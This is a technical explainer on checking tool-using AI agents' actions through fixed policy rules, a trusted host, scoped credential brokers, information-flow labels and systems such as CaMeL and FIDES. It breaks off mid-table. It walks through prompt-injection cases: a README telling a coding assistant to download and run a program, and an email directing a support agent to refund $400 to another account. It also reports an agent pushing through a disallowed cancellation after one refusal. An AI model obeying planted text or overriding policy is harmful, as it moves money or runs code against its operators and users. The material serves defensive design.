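# Checking and confirming the actions of tool-using AI agents: fixed policy, trusted host, scoped tool brokers and independent readback

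## How an agent's proposal becomes an effect

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are software functions that look up a record, send a message, run a command or move money. The model picks a tool and supplies its inputs, and ordinary software then runs it. A reader can disregard a plain chatbot's bad text, but an agent's mistake can cause an effect, which is a change in the world outside the model, such as a payment, a deleted record or a sent email. Many effects are hard or impossible to reverse.

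Security engineers have placed controls outside the model, at the point where its output turns into an effect. Four such controls can work in sequence: fixed rules that allow or deny each action, a trusted host that is the only component able to have an action executed, brokers that hold narrowly limited credentials, and a separate reading of the result. All four depend on the fact that a model's output does nothing until other software acts on it.

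### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, describes the arrangement as a contract. The developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name and a schema, meaning a description of the inputs the tool takes. From there the application runs a loop:

1. The application sends the model the user's message together with the list of tools.
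2. The model returns a final answer or one or more tool calls. A tool call is a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments.
3. The application reads the name and the arguments and runs the operation.
4. The application sends the conversation back to the model with the result added at the end.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until a response arrives with no tool call in it.

Each call also carries an identifier, which, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, serves to match the result to the call later.

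*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a call to a tool named `shell`, and the call's arguments include the command `cat README.md`. Codex runs the command, adds the file's text to the conversation under the call's identifier, and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of these rounds.

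The tool call in that example is only text. If Codex had discarded it, no file would have opened. In Anthropic's words, the model "never runs anything on its own". Das (2026) bases the design in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution* on this separation between proposing a call and running it. The document is one inventor's Internet-Draft, a work in progress and not an internet standard. Its useful term for a tool call is "Candidate Act", and a call should stay one until something has checked that exact call immediately before it runs.

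The gap between proposal and execution is easy to overlook because the simplest loop runs a tool as soon as the model requests it. Anthropic summarizes its own loop in one line: while the model's response contains a tool request, run the tool and continue. That line explains a mechanism and isn't presented as a security design, but an application that does nothing more will execute whatever call the model outputs, without checking the tool or its arguments.

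Anthropic's own servers run web search, page fetching and code execution, and these operations have usually finished before the application sees the response. A developer can choose not to enable such a tool, but cannot easily inspect each call before it runs. The controls that follow apply to tools that the developer's side executes, which Anthropic says account for the vast majority of traffic.

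### Manipulation and error

Harmful tool calls come either from somebody manipulating the model or from the model's own mistakes.

Manipulation usually takes the form of prompt injection, in which the model follows text in data the agent reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls this indirect injection and reserves "direct" injection for cases where the attacker is the one prompting the model. In one indirect attack the survey traces, a user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up locally. An attacker has added a line to one project's README telling the AI to download and execute a program. The assistant fetches the project, the README enters the model's context (the text the model works from), the model emits a shell call, and the loop runs the attacker's program. The attacker needed no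 access to the user's machine, only write access to a page the assistant would read.

Better wording of the prompt does not remove the cause, which is that an agent mixes instructions and data in one channel (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*). The mixing happens in step 4 of the loop, when the README's text joins the conversation that holds the user's request. Codex attaches a role to each message, such as "developer" or "user", and Bolin explains that the role indicates how much weight the content should have. This weighting makes the model less likely to follow planted text but does not guarantee that it won't.

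Even without an attacker, a model can misplace a decimal point, confuse two orders, or carry out a vague request too broadly. The harm depends largely on what the agent's credentials permit. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for checking agents' actions as they happen, gives the example of a calendar integration with administrator rights over a company's entire workspace. With those rights, a small reasoning error or a prompt injection can have large consequences.

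A check at the point of execution does not have to determine whether a call results from an accident or an attack, because the call looks the same either way. The difference matters to whoever writes the check. Rough rules will catch many accidents, because accidents are not designed to evade them, but an attacker can keep trying variants until one passes.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused their authority on somebody else's behalf long before language models existed. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

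Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also set the compiler to record usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the file for debugging output. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler's licence covered it, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

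Hardy traces the failure to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, with no way to indicate which one a given request relied on. Refusing all file names in SYSX would have blocked users who had legitimate reasons to write there, and a list of forbidden files would have needed an update with every new sensitive file. The operating system's rule for opening a file eventually grew to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to give the compiler a capability for the destination, and could not give it one for the billing file without already holding that capability.

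Aljumaily and colleagues observe that an agent under prompt injection re-creates this situation. It holds its operator's authority and reads text from strangers. The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect, because the model's context mixes the operator's instructions with the stranger's text before the model makes any call. The compiler's code kept the two file names apart and lacked only a way to pass that distinction on to the operating system.

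### The reference monitor

The standard for a check that can withstand this sort of abuse comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could run arbitrary programs. Dehghantanha's survey similarly recommends treating a language model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output needs validation before anything executes it.

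Anderson's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device with a list of what that user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof. Whoever can alter the checker can void its decisions.
- Every access must go through it. If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the same standard.
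- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it decides correctly in all cases.

These requirements are hard to satisfy, as Anderson showed with a commercial system of the time, the HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so some accesses went unchecked. If the operating system itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

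Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, three of which recur throughout the design of agent controls. Least privilege means giving every program and user only the rights the job requires, which limits the damage from both accidents and attacks. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object, and being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing an earlier answer, since the permission may have changed. Fail-safe defaults means refusing access unless a rule grants it, because a mistake in a rule that grants access tends to block someone who soon complains, while a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to allow it, and nobody may notice.

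In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while complete mediation had failed to thrive. An agent loop is an unusually good place to revive complete mediation, provided every tool call passes through one piece of code.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a monitor

The simplest safeguard is to tell the model what not to do. An operator can write "never refund more than the customer paid" into the model's instructions, and a good model will usually comply. But the instruction fails all three of Anderson's requirements. It is not tamper-proof, because anyone who can get text in front of the model can try to override it. It influences which call the model writes but doesn't check the call afterwards, so a call that violates it goes to execution like any other. Its reliability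 depends on how an entire neural network behaves on every possible input, which nobody can fully analyse or test.

Testing by attack does not fill the last gap, because it can reveal flaws but cannot show that a system is secure. Anderson made this point about the "tiger teams" who tried to break into commercial computer systems, including some that had supposedly been modified for security. When a team failed, the only honest conclusion was that the system's security was unknown. Prompt defences have run into the same difficulty. Aljumaily and colleagues cite work by Nasr and others, who bypassed twelve recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success against most had originally been reported as near zero. In Aljumaily and colleagues' own experiment, adding a warning to the prompt reduced the rate at which the smaller of two open-weights models obeyed injected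 instructions only from 67% to 65%. The larger model's rate fell from 86% to 55%. Both models were small (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), so these percentages are a poor guide to the strongest current systems, but the experiment shows that the effect of the same warning can depend on the model.

Prompt instructions are still useful because a model given the rules proposes fewer calls that break them. Bolin describes how Codex gives the model a message specifying which folders it may write to and when to ask the user for permission. For the shell tool, a sandbox (a restricted environment for running commands) backs up these instructions. The sandbox does not cover other tools, so they have to supply their own protection. These include tools that reach Codex through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

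### A refund, and the four controls

One invented case will serve from here on. A company runs a support agent that can read orders and emails and can issue refunds. A customer paid $40 for order 4817 and wants the money back, and the company asks the agent to handle it. One of the emails the agent reads contains a passage telling it to refund $400 to a different account. The model emits this call:

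```
{"name": "create_refund",
 "arguments": {"order": 4817, "amount": 400.00,
               "destination": "other-account"}}
```

In the simplest loop, the application passes the call to the payment system with the company's valid credentials, and the refund is paid. A list of permitted tools would not have stopped it, because refunds are the agent's job and the refund tool is on the list. Checking the credentials would not have helped either, because they are genuine, and a sandbox would still have let the agent use a tool it is supposed to use. Das discusses almost the same situation at a support desk and derives the requirement that approval of a refund of 12.00 must not authorise one of 1,200.00. A check has to cover the arguments of the call as well as the name of the tool.

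The four controls divide up that work. The host receives the call before anything else happens, but it may not act until the policy has returned a verdict, so the policy comes first:

1. The policy is a set of explicit rules that software applies to each call with no language model in the decision, and it can establish that the call falls within limits somebody set in advance, but not that those limits are right or that the customer deserves a refund.
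2. The trusted host is the ordinary software that submits each call to the policy and alone can have it executed, and it can establish that only the call that passed goes forward, with its arguments unchanged, but not that passing it was wise.
3. The tool broker is a service that holds the real credentials, and it can establish that the call carries authority for, say, one refund of at most $40 on order 4817, but not that the payment system then did its part.
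4. Independent readback is a read-only query to the payment system that relies on neither the agent's account nor the tool's success message, and it can establish whether a $40 refund now stands against the order, but it comes too late to stop a wrong payment.

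## Checking one proposed call against fixed rules

The policy check is a function of three things: the name of the tool, the arguments of the call, and the current state of the system that the call would change. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write it as

`g(tool_name, args, db_state) → {allow, reject}`

and attach two conditions. The function may not call a language model, and it may read the database but not write to it. The same call against the same state then always gets the same verdict, and anyone who disputes a decision can rerun it.

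Allowing or blocking a call is often too limited a choice, since a company may want a person to review large refunds without banning them. Sigdel and Baral (2026), in *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, describe a version that can also hold a call for human approval or rewrite its arguments before it runs. Precedents for the mechanism include the rule systems AgentSpec and AEGIS. Reddy and colleagues claim only their measurements as new.

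### From call to verdict

The injected $400 refund call goes through five steps.

1. **Parse the call against the tool's schema.** The order must be a whole number, the amount a number and the destination a string, with no extra fields. The injected refund passes, because nothing is wrong with its form.

2. **Put the arguments into one canonical form**, so that each value has a single spelling. The inputs `400`, `400.00` and `"400"` all become 40,000 cents. Rules that compare raw text are easy to get round. Sigdel and Baral give a sample policy that allows any file path beginning with the workspace folder, and `repo/../secrets` begins with `repo/` while pointing outside it, so the policy needs a further rule against `../`. Software that resolves the path first needs only the one comparison. Sometimes the canonical form takes knowledge of the business. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How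 Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, had a rule against changing the endpoints of a trip, and had to make it treat New York's LaGuardia and JFK airports as one place, because correct solutions to their test tasks swapped them.

3. **Look up the state.** The model supplied only an order number. Software uses it to fetch the order record, which shows $40 paid by card and nothing refunded so far. These facts have to come from the company's own database, since a stranger's email may have shaped everything in the conversation. (Keeping the record from changing before the refund runs is a job for the trusted host.)

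4. **Evaluate the rules** on the canonical arguments and the record.

5. **Return the verdict with a reason.** *Secure Agents*, a blog article with a worked policy for cancelling contracts, shows what happens without one. An employee asks an agent to cancel a contract worth more than $10,000, which needs a manager's approval. A policy server refuses the call with a bare "403" error code. The agent takes this for a fault, tries three times, and tells the employee that the procurement system isn't responding.

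### Default deny, and prohibitions that always win

Companies can write such rules in ordinary code, but dedicated policy languages make them easier to review. Cedar, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is one. A Cedar request has four parts: who is acting, what action they want to take, on which resource, and in what context. Every rule either permits or forbids. The Cedar documentation gives the procedure for combining them:

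1. If any forbid rule applies to the request, the decision is deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule applies, the decision is allow.
3. If no rule applies, the decision is deny.

A policy for the refund case needs a limit on the amount and a condition on the destination. The amount may not exceed what the customer paid minus what the company has already refunded, and the money must go back to the original payment method. In Cedar:

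```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"create_refund",
  resource is Order
) when {
  context.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.amount_cents <= resource.paid_cents - resource.refunded_cents &&
  context.destination == resource.payment_method
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"create_refund", resource)
when { resource.under_dispute };
```

Here `context` holds the canonical arguments and `resource` is the order record. The line requiring a positive amount is there because a refund of minus $40 would satisfy "at most $40". If nobody has disputed order 4817, the policy gives these verdicts:

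| Proposed refund on order 4817 | Refunded so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $400 to another account | $0 | Deny: amount and destination both fail |
| $40 to another account | $0 | Deny: destination fails |
| $40 to the original card | $0 | Allow |
| $40 to the original card, a second time | $40 | Deny: nothing is left to refund |
| $25 to the original card | $15 | Allow |

Rule 3 of the procedure is default deny, which Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults. If the company adds a tool without writing a rule for it, the agent can't use the tool. Rule 1 lets an operator impose a prohibition without finding and editing every permission it conflicts with. AWS's *policy integration*, for example, pairs a permit for refunds under $500 with an emergency rule that forbids all refunds. AWS also reports using automated reasoning to prove that Cedar denies by default, that forbid overrides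 permit, and that rule order doesn't affect the result. The proof covers only how rules combine, so it wouldn't catch a refund limit with an extra zero.

When evaluating a rule causes an error, for example because a record lacks a field, Cedar skips that rule and reports the error alongside its decision. If the order record has no `under_dispute` field, Cedar skips the prohibition above and the permit still applies. If the record has no `refunded_cents` field, Cedar skips the permit and denies the request. A limit is therefore safer as a condition of the permit than as a separate prohibition, unless the application checks the reported errors and acts on them.

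Writing a limit into the permit is safer, but it makes denials harder to explain. When Cedar denies a request because no permit applied, it has no rule to name as the cause. Of the five denials in the test cases of *Secure Agents*, two name a forbid rule and three report only that no permit matched. One of those three is the missing manager's approval, the case that opens the article, so the agent would not learn what was missing even under the article's improved design. A policy author can write the limit twice, once in the permit for safety and once as a named forbid rule for the explanation.

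Rego, the language of the open-source engine Open Policy Agent, leaves more of this to the author. The same refund rule looks like this:

```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "create_refund"
    input.amount_cents > 0
    input.amount_cents <= input.order.paid_cents - input.order.refunded_cents
    input.destination == input.order.payment_method
}
```

Every line inside the braces must hold for the rule to apply. The first line denies requests by default. Without it, a request that matches no rule has no result, and the calling software has to decide how to treat that. Rego has no built-in forbid either, so an author who wants one must add it as another condition.

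### Tool lists, argument rules and task limits

The simplest policy is a list of permitted tools, and it allows the $400 refund. Sigdel and Baral tested such lists by replaying recorded sequences of tool calls against simulated tools, with no language model involved. They altered 20% of the eligible calls into misuse, such as file paths outside the workspace and dangerous shell commands. Over 225 runs, schema checks blocked none of the misuse, either alone or combined with a tool list. Adding rules on arguments and limits on the number and cost of calls blocked 59.7%.

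With the rules in place, the share of tasks completed fell from 35.6% to 13.3%, although the rules denied only 6.7% of harmless calls. One wrong denial can cause a task that needs many calls to fail, and the new limits on calls may also have cut some tasks short. The zero for schema checks is odd, since the catalogue of misuse includes malformed values such as a timeout of "fast", which a schema check should catch. The experiment supports the ranking of the policies better than it supports any of the percentages.

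Argument rules differ in what they compare the argument with. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule for an agent's refund tool that permits a refund when the user is John and `context.input.amount < 500`. The rule's conditions can refer to the call's parameters and the user's login token, but neither contains the amount paid on the order. A $400 refund on a $40 order therefore passes if John is the user, and catching it requires comparing the refund with the order record.

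Even a rule that checks the record can allow the wrong action. Suppose a planted email asks for a $60 refund on order 4818, to be returned to the card of the other customer who paid for it. The request meets every condition in the refund policy, but order 4818 is not part of the agent's task. Stopping this refund requires a limit tied to the task. Oracle A-Team, a group at the software company Oracle, built a prototype of this kind of limit with Open Policy Agent. If a user who may both read and delete files asks to see this month's sales report, the prototype locks in that request before the agent acts. If the agent then tries to delete the report, the prototype blocks the call because deletion is outside the request. If the agent tries to read another team's private report, the task check may allow it, but the company policy blocks it. Oracle A-Team describes the design but gives no measurements,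 and the limit depends on correctly turning a user's sentence into a list of permitted actions.

### Tools that accept any well-formed call

How much a check adds depends on the tool behind it. Some tools enforce their own rules. For example, a shop's cancellation tool may test whether an order is still pending and return an error if it isn't. Other tools carry out any well-formed call. Such a tool will cancel a non-refundable ticket and report success, so neither the agent nor the operator can tell that something went wrong.

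Reddy and colleagues studied permissive tools in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service under a written policy while another model plays the customer. Scoring depends on the final state of the database. They used its airline tasks, where the tools leave most of the policy to the agent. (The airline's policy document itself warns twice that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules, as Zhang and colleagues point out.) The experiment ran 50 tasks, five times each, with and without four read-only rules:

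- Deny a cancellation unless fare, timing, insurance and flown segments make the booking eligible.
- Deny a baggage change that misprices free bags or removes bags against policy.
- Deny any change to the number of passengers.
- Deny a write to a record that the agent has not read in this session. (This one depends on earlier calls as well as on the database.)

A denied call never reached the tool, and the agent received the reason for the denial instead of a result. The agent ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, and gpt-4.1 simulated the customer. The researchers then repeated the experiment with new random seeds and tested the same rules on the stronger gpt-5.2.

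| Agent model | Success without rules | Success with rules | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 5 runs per task | 74 of 250 (29.6%) | 105 of 250 (42.0%) | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| gpt-4o-mini, 15 new runs per task | 231 of 750 (30.8%) | 323 of 750 (43.1%) | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| gpt-5.2, 5 runs per task | 153 of 250 (61.2%) | 179 of 250 (71.6%) | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

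Without the rules, 78% of the small model's failures were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool had raised an error. A silent failure can also be a permitted booking on the wrong flight, which none of the four rules would catch. If the 78% describes the same baseline runs, about 137 of the 176 failures were silent, whereas the rules recovered a net 31 failures.

Consistency improved more than the average did. Only 8.0% of tasks succeeded in all five runs without the rules, against 26.0% with them. The rules also helped in a task where the customer lies to get a cancellation that isn't allowed. The small model and gpt-4.1 solved it in 16 of 16 runs with the rules, and in at most 1 of 16 without. The cancellation rule checks the booking record, so the customer's lie doesn't affect the result of the check.

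To test whether the rules caused the gain, the researchers split the tasks by whether any rule had denied a call. On the 26 tasks with a denial, success rose from 18 to 43 of 130 runs, or 19.2 points. On the other 24 it rose from 56 to 62 of 120, or 5.0 points. Weighting each group by its share of the tasks gives back the overall result:

26/50 × 19.2 + 24/50 × 5.0 = 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4 points

The 2.4 points come from tasks in which no rule took effect, and are probably chance, since the interval for that group runs from −5.0 to 14.2. A cautious estimate of the rules' effect is about 10 points. The two groups differed more for gpt-5.2, whose success rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks with a denial and fell from 76.9% to 74.4% on the other 32. Nobody has replicated that run, and its overall interval nearly includes zero.

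Two comparisons with other tools and tasks fit the explanation. In τ²-bench's retail domain, where the tools enforce their own conditions, adding rules reduced successful runs from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a bug in one rule blocked retries that the tool would have accepted. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly, a rule that checked calls against the available tools denied nothing in 200 entries. It is simpler to put a rule inside the tool when the tool can enforce it, but an agent's operator often doesn't own the tool and can then only check calls before they reach it.

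### The same rules, one at a time

Reddy and colleagues also audited individual rules, including a fifth rule on basic-economy tickets that they had left out of the main set. They counted a denial as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoids the denied write. They then removed each rule in turn from the set of five and measured success again.

| Rule | Denials | Correct | Change in success when removed (points) |
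|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 (100%) | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 (78%) | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 (5%) | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 (83%) | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 (100%) | +4 |

The baggage rule was explicit, readable, deterministic and written from the policy document, yet 40 of its 42 blocks stopped legitimate requests. The main result includes this rule.

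The researchers conclude that the cancellation rule accounts for nearly all the gain. It made most of the correct denials, but removing it lowered success by only 2 points, which is hard to reconcile with a total gain of 12. Removing the passenger rule, which was right all nine times, strangely raised success by 4 points. Differences this small may be noise, since the interval for the overall result is 17 points wide. The audit of correctness is firmer evidence because it compares individual denials with a known answer. Even so, the researchers wrote and tested the rules on the same 50 tasks, and the replication reused those tasks with different seeds.

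They also acknowledge that the reason given with a denial may help the agent as much as the block does. An experiment by Zhang and colleagues on the same airline tasks helps separate the two effects. They had a model compile 16 rules from the policy, checked them by hand, and used them in several ways with the open-weights model Qwen3-235B. With no enforcement, the model succeeded in 39% of runs and carried out 26 writes that broke a rule. When software showed the relevant facts and rules alongside each record, success was 52%, with 4 violations. When software refused a bad call once but let an identical second attempt through, success was 49%, with 8 violations; in one, the agent went ahead with an ineligible cancellation "as a goodwill gesture". When software refused bad calls every time, success was 54%, with no violations.

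The three success rates are within each other's margins of error, so information alone may account for much of the gain in completed tasks, but it was refusal that brought the violations to zero.

Outright refusal barely improved task success for a second model, Qwen3.6-35B, which went from 73.0% to 75.5%, a difference well within chance. Only 7 of its 200 runs included an attempted write that the rules could catch. Most of its damage came from calls that the policy permits but that contained a wrong flight, payment or passenger detail. The benefit to task success therefore depends on how often a model breaks the rules, and model size was a poor guide to that. A refund limit is kept in front of a well-behaved agent to stop rare violations, and benchmarks of this size provide little evidence about them.

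### What fixed rules cannot settle

A rule can only use facts that software can look up. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, identified 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy. Software can check 14 of them from the call's arguments alone, such as the limit of five passengers per booking. By a count of their catalogue, another 10 require only the arguments and a database record. The remaining 19 depend on what happened in the conversation, for example whether the agent offered insurance or whether the customer said yes after seeing the full details.

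More computation does not help with those 19, and Kang and colleagues prove a small theorem to that effect. Let A be the proposed call, H the conversation and earlier tool results before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies with the policy. A check that sees only A must give the same score to identical calls, whatever came before them. If squared error measures its mistakes, its lowest possible expected error exceeds that of a check that also sees H by exactly

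E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ]

which is the average amount by which compliance varies among identical calls. Suppose an agent makes the same booking call in two kinds of conversation, equally often: the customer has confirmed, or has not. Then p is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the other half, the variance is 1/4, and the best available score is a constant 50%, which is a coin toss. Reading the database helps only if something has recorded the confirmation there.

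The share of a policy that fixed rules cannot cover depends on the policy and who wrote it. *PROBE* (2026) describes a simulated flight-booking service with 20 policies. Sixteen work as deterministic tests, and the four that do not include explicit confirmation. Fixed rules cover a larger share here than in the airline's policy, but the researchers specified these policies for automatic checking, and their tests can also read the agent's replies. *LEANGUARD* (2026) covers the retail, airline and telecom policies of τ²-bench with 45 rules over 43 tools, and formalises only the part of each policy that a check on tools can enforce.

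A rule can also be decidable but wrong, and it then makes the same error every time the case comes up. In the AWS refund rule, the stated requirement is "$500 or less" but the code has `< 500`, so a customer owed exactly $500 can never get the refund through that agent. A model that misreads a policy might get it right on another attempt.

*NOMOS* (2026) reports larger cases, found by replaying rules over recordings of successful runs by an agent without rules. A rule requiring confirmation before a flight booking would have refused 5 of the 6 booking calls in those runs. An early telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests, but the same condition applied to a different tool refused none of 44 calls, a difference no one could have predicted from the text of the condition.

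Overblocking can do more harm than the violations it prevents. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, which turns a written policy into Python checks, on the airline tasks with three commercial models. With ToolGuard, the share of tasks completed in all four attempts rose from 46% to 52% for GPT 5.4, but fell from 72% to 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 48% to 44% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The checks blocked 71% to 79% of attempted writes. Kang and colleagues were promoting a competing method that uses a language model as the checker, but their result agrees with the baggage rule in showing that bad rules can hurt a model that already follows the policy more than good rules can help it.

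Finally, a correct denial does not finish the task. The refund policy can stop the $400 payment to a stranger's account, but the agent must still propose the $40 refund that the customer is owed. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, the agent kept running into the same denial until it failed, in all five runs. With gpt-5.2, results got worse on three tasks where rules had fired.

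## Rules that depend on earlier calls and on where data came from

A support agent reads an internal fraud note on order 4817, then emails the customer a minute later. The company allows both calls, but together they may leak the note. A check that uses only the proposed call and the database will miss the leak, because reading a file leaves no trace in the order record.

The checker needs to remember earlier calls. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives an example with only two states. The checker starts in the state "no file read", where any call may run. Reading a file moves it permanently to the state "file read", where it refuses every send. That stops the leak, but it also stops the agent from sending any email once it has opened a file. A more useful rule must distinguish between files or depend on whether the email contains the file's contents.

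### What the checker has to record

The simplest record is a count. If a task calls for one email, the checker counts sends and refuses the second. Other rules concern order, such as requiring a review between reading a report and sending it. Some rules need values from earlier results. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present a system in which a language model writes a policy for each task. They describe a refund policy that requires the agent to list the transactions first and then lets it pay only a sender and an amount on that list. The checker must also keep a record of approvals, so that it can cancel a manager's approval once the agent has used it and prevent reuse.

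Quotas are harder to get right than they look. Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, a policy language for agents, give an example with two files, A and B. The policy holds two permissions, and the checker charges each deletion to the first one that fits and still has quota left:

1. Delete B, once.
2. Delete A, once.

If permission 1 allows one deletion of B and permission 2 allows one deletion of A, an agent can delete A and then B. An administrator then widens permission 1 to "A or B, once". Deleting A now uses up permission 1, and the agent can't delete B because permission 2 covers only A. The wider permission breaks a task that used to work, and it also lets the agent delete A twice.

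A better rule for choosing which permission a deletion counts against does not solve this in general. Suppose one permission allows deleting either A or B, and another allows deleting either A or C. When the agent deletes A, the checker has to count the deletion against one of them. Choosing the first blocks a later deletion of B, choosing the second blocks a later deletion of C, and the checker cannot predict which will come. Giving every file its own permission would avoid the problem, but then nobody could deliberately set a limit shared by several files.

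### Labels for trust and secrecy

A list of past calls shows that the agent read the fraud note, but not whether the note's text ended up in the email. Information-flow control tracks this by attaching a label to each piece of data and carrying the label along as software copies or combines the data. In the version for agents that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) set out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a label has two parts:

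- **Integrity** is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). Untrusted data is data an attacker may have written.
- **Confidentiality** is the set of people who may read the data.

An output inherits the labels of all its inputs through an operation called the join, written ⊔. One untrusted input makes the output untrusted. For confidentiality the join keeps only the people who may read every input:

`T ⊔ U = U`

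`{staff, customer} ⊔ {staff} = {staff}`

A rule for sending email can then make two tests. Every recipient must belong to the reader set of the body, and both the address and the decision to send must be trusted. Suppose the company asks the agent to email the customer about order 4817. The data carries these labels:

| Data | Integrity | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Order record | T | staff, customer |
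| Internal fraud note | T | staff |
| Address in the customer's account | T | staff, customer |
| Incoming email with the planted passage | U | staff, customer |

Assume for now that the decision to send is trusted. The rule gives these verdicts:

| Body | Recipient's address | Label of the body | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order record | Customer's, from the account | T, {staff, customer} | Allow |
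| Order record and fraud note | Customer's, from the account | T, {staff} | Deny: the customer may not read the note |
| Order record | A stranger's, from the email | T, {staff, customer} | Deny: both tests fail |
| Order record | An employee's, from the email | T, {staff, customer} | Deny: the address is untrusted |
| Summary of the email | Customer's, from the account | U, {staff, customer} | Allow |

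The employee in the fourth row is entitled to read the record, so the call would pass if confidentiality were the only test. It fails the integrity test because the destination came from a stranger's text. In the last row, untrusted text goes to the right person. A planted passage could still make that summary false or empty. A company concerned about this can also require the message body to be trusted, but then the agent can never summarise incoming mail.

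### How one email taints a whole conversation

In the ordinary agent loop, the decision to send is rarely trusted. A model's output may depend on anything in its context, and there is no precise way to trace which words influenced it. Costa and colleagues therefore give each output the join of the labels of everything the model has been shown. Once the agent has read the customer's email, all its later calls are untrusted, including the correct $40 refund to the original card, so the agent can't do its job if refunds require a trusted decision.

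AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with planted prompt injections for testing security. With no attack under way, adding labels and checks to an ordinary agent cut its success on the banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%.

A company can send calls from a tainted session to a person instead of denying them, as Aljumaily and colleagues do in simulation. Another approach is to estimate which messages influenced an answer and generate the answer again from those alone. CaMeL and FIDES, both from 2025, instead keep untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. They build on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans the calls without reading untrusted text, and a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

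### CaMeL

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, the privileged model sees the user's request and writes a complete program before any outside data arrives. For the refund, it might look like this:

```
order  = get_order(4817)
email  = get_customer_email(4817)
reason = ask_quarantined_model("Why does the customer want a refund?", email)
create_refund(4817, order.paid_cents, order.payment_method)
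add_note(4817, reason)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. The email goes only to the quarantined model, whose answer is stored in the variable `reason`. The planted passage can corrupt the note on the order, but it cannot change the amount or the destination, or add a call.

Fixing the program in advance does not protect the data it handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, gives the example of a program that reads a chat channel, has the quarantined model extract Bob's email address, and sends Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel can make the quarantined model return a different address, and the program will then send the message there. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy function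 that checks these tags and can refuse an address that came from the channel.

CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an undefended system, according to Aljumaily and colleagues. As with Cedar, the proof does not show that the policies are right. The program can contain branches, but it cannot add steps that appear only in the data. CaMeL therefore cannot carry out a request such as "Do everything on my to-do list", because the planner would have to read the list before writing the program.

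### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the step-by-step loop but hides some data from the planner. When a tool returns data whose label would taint the planner's context, software stores the data and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass that name to another tool or to a quarantined model. It can also read the variable's contents, but this taints its context and limits what it may do afterwards.

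Another option is to limit how much the planner learns from untrusted data. The planner can ask the quarantined model whether an email contains a meeting request, and software can force the answer to be yes or no. A policy may accept this one bit of untrusted influence because a yes or no cannot carry an instruction. An attacker can still flip the answer, so the calls permitted after either answer have to be tolerable. The researchers left forced answers out of the version they tested because they found them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

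These are the shares of tasks completed without an attack, with GPT-4o as the model:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
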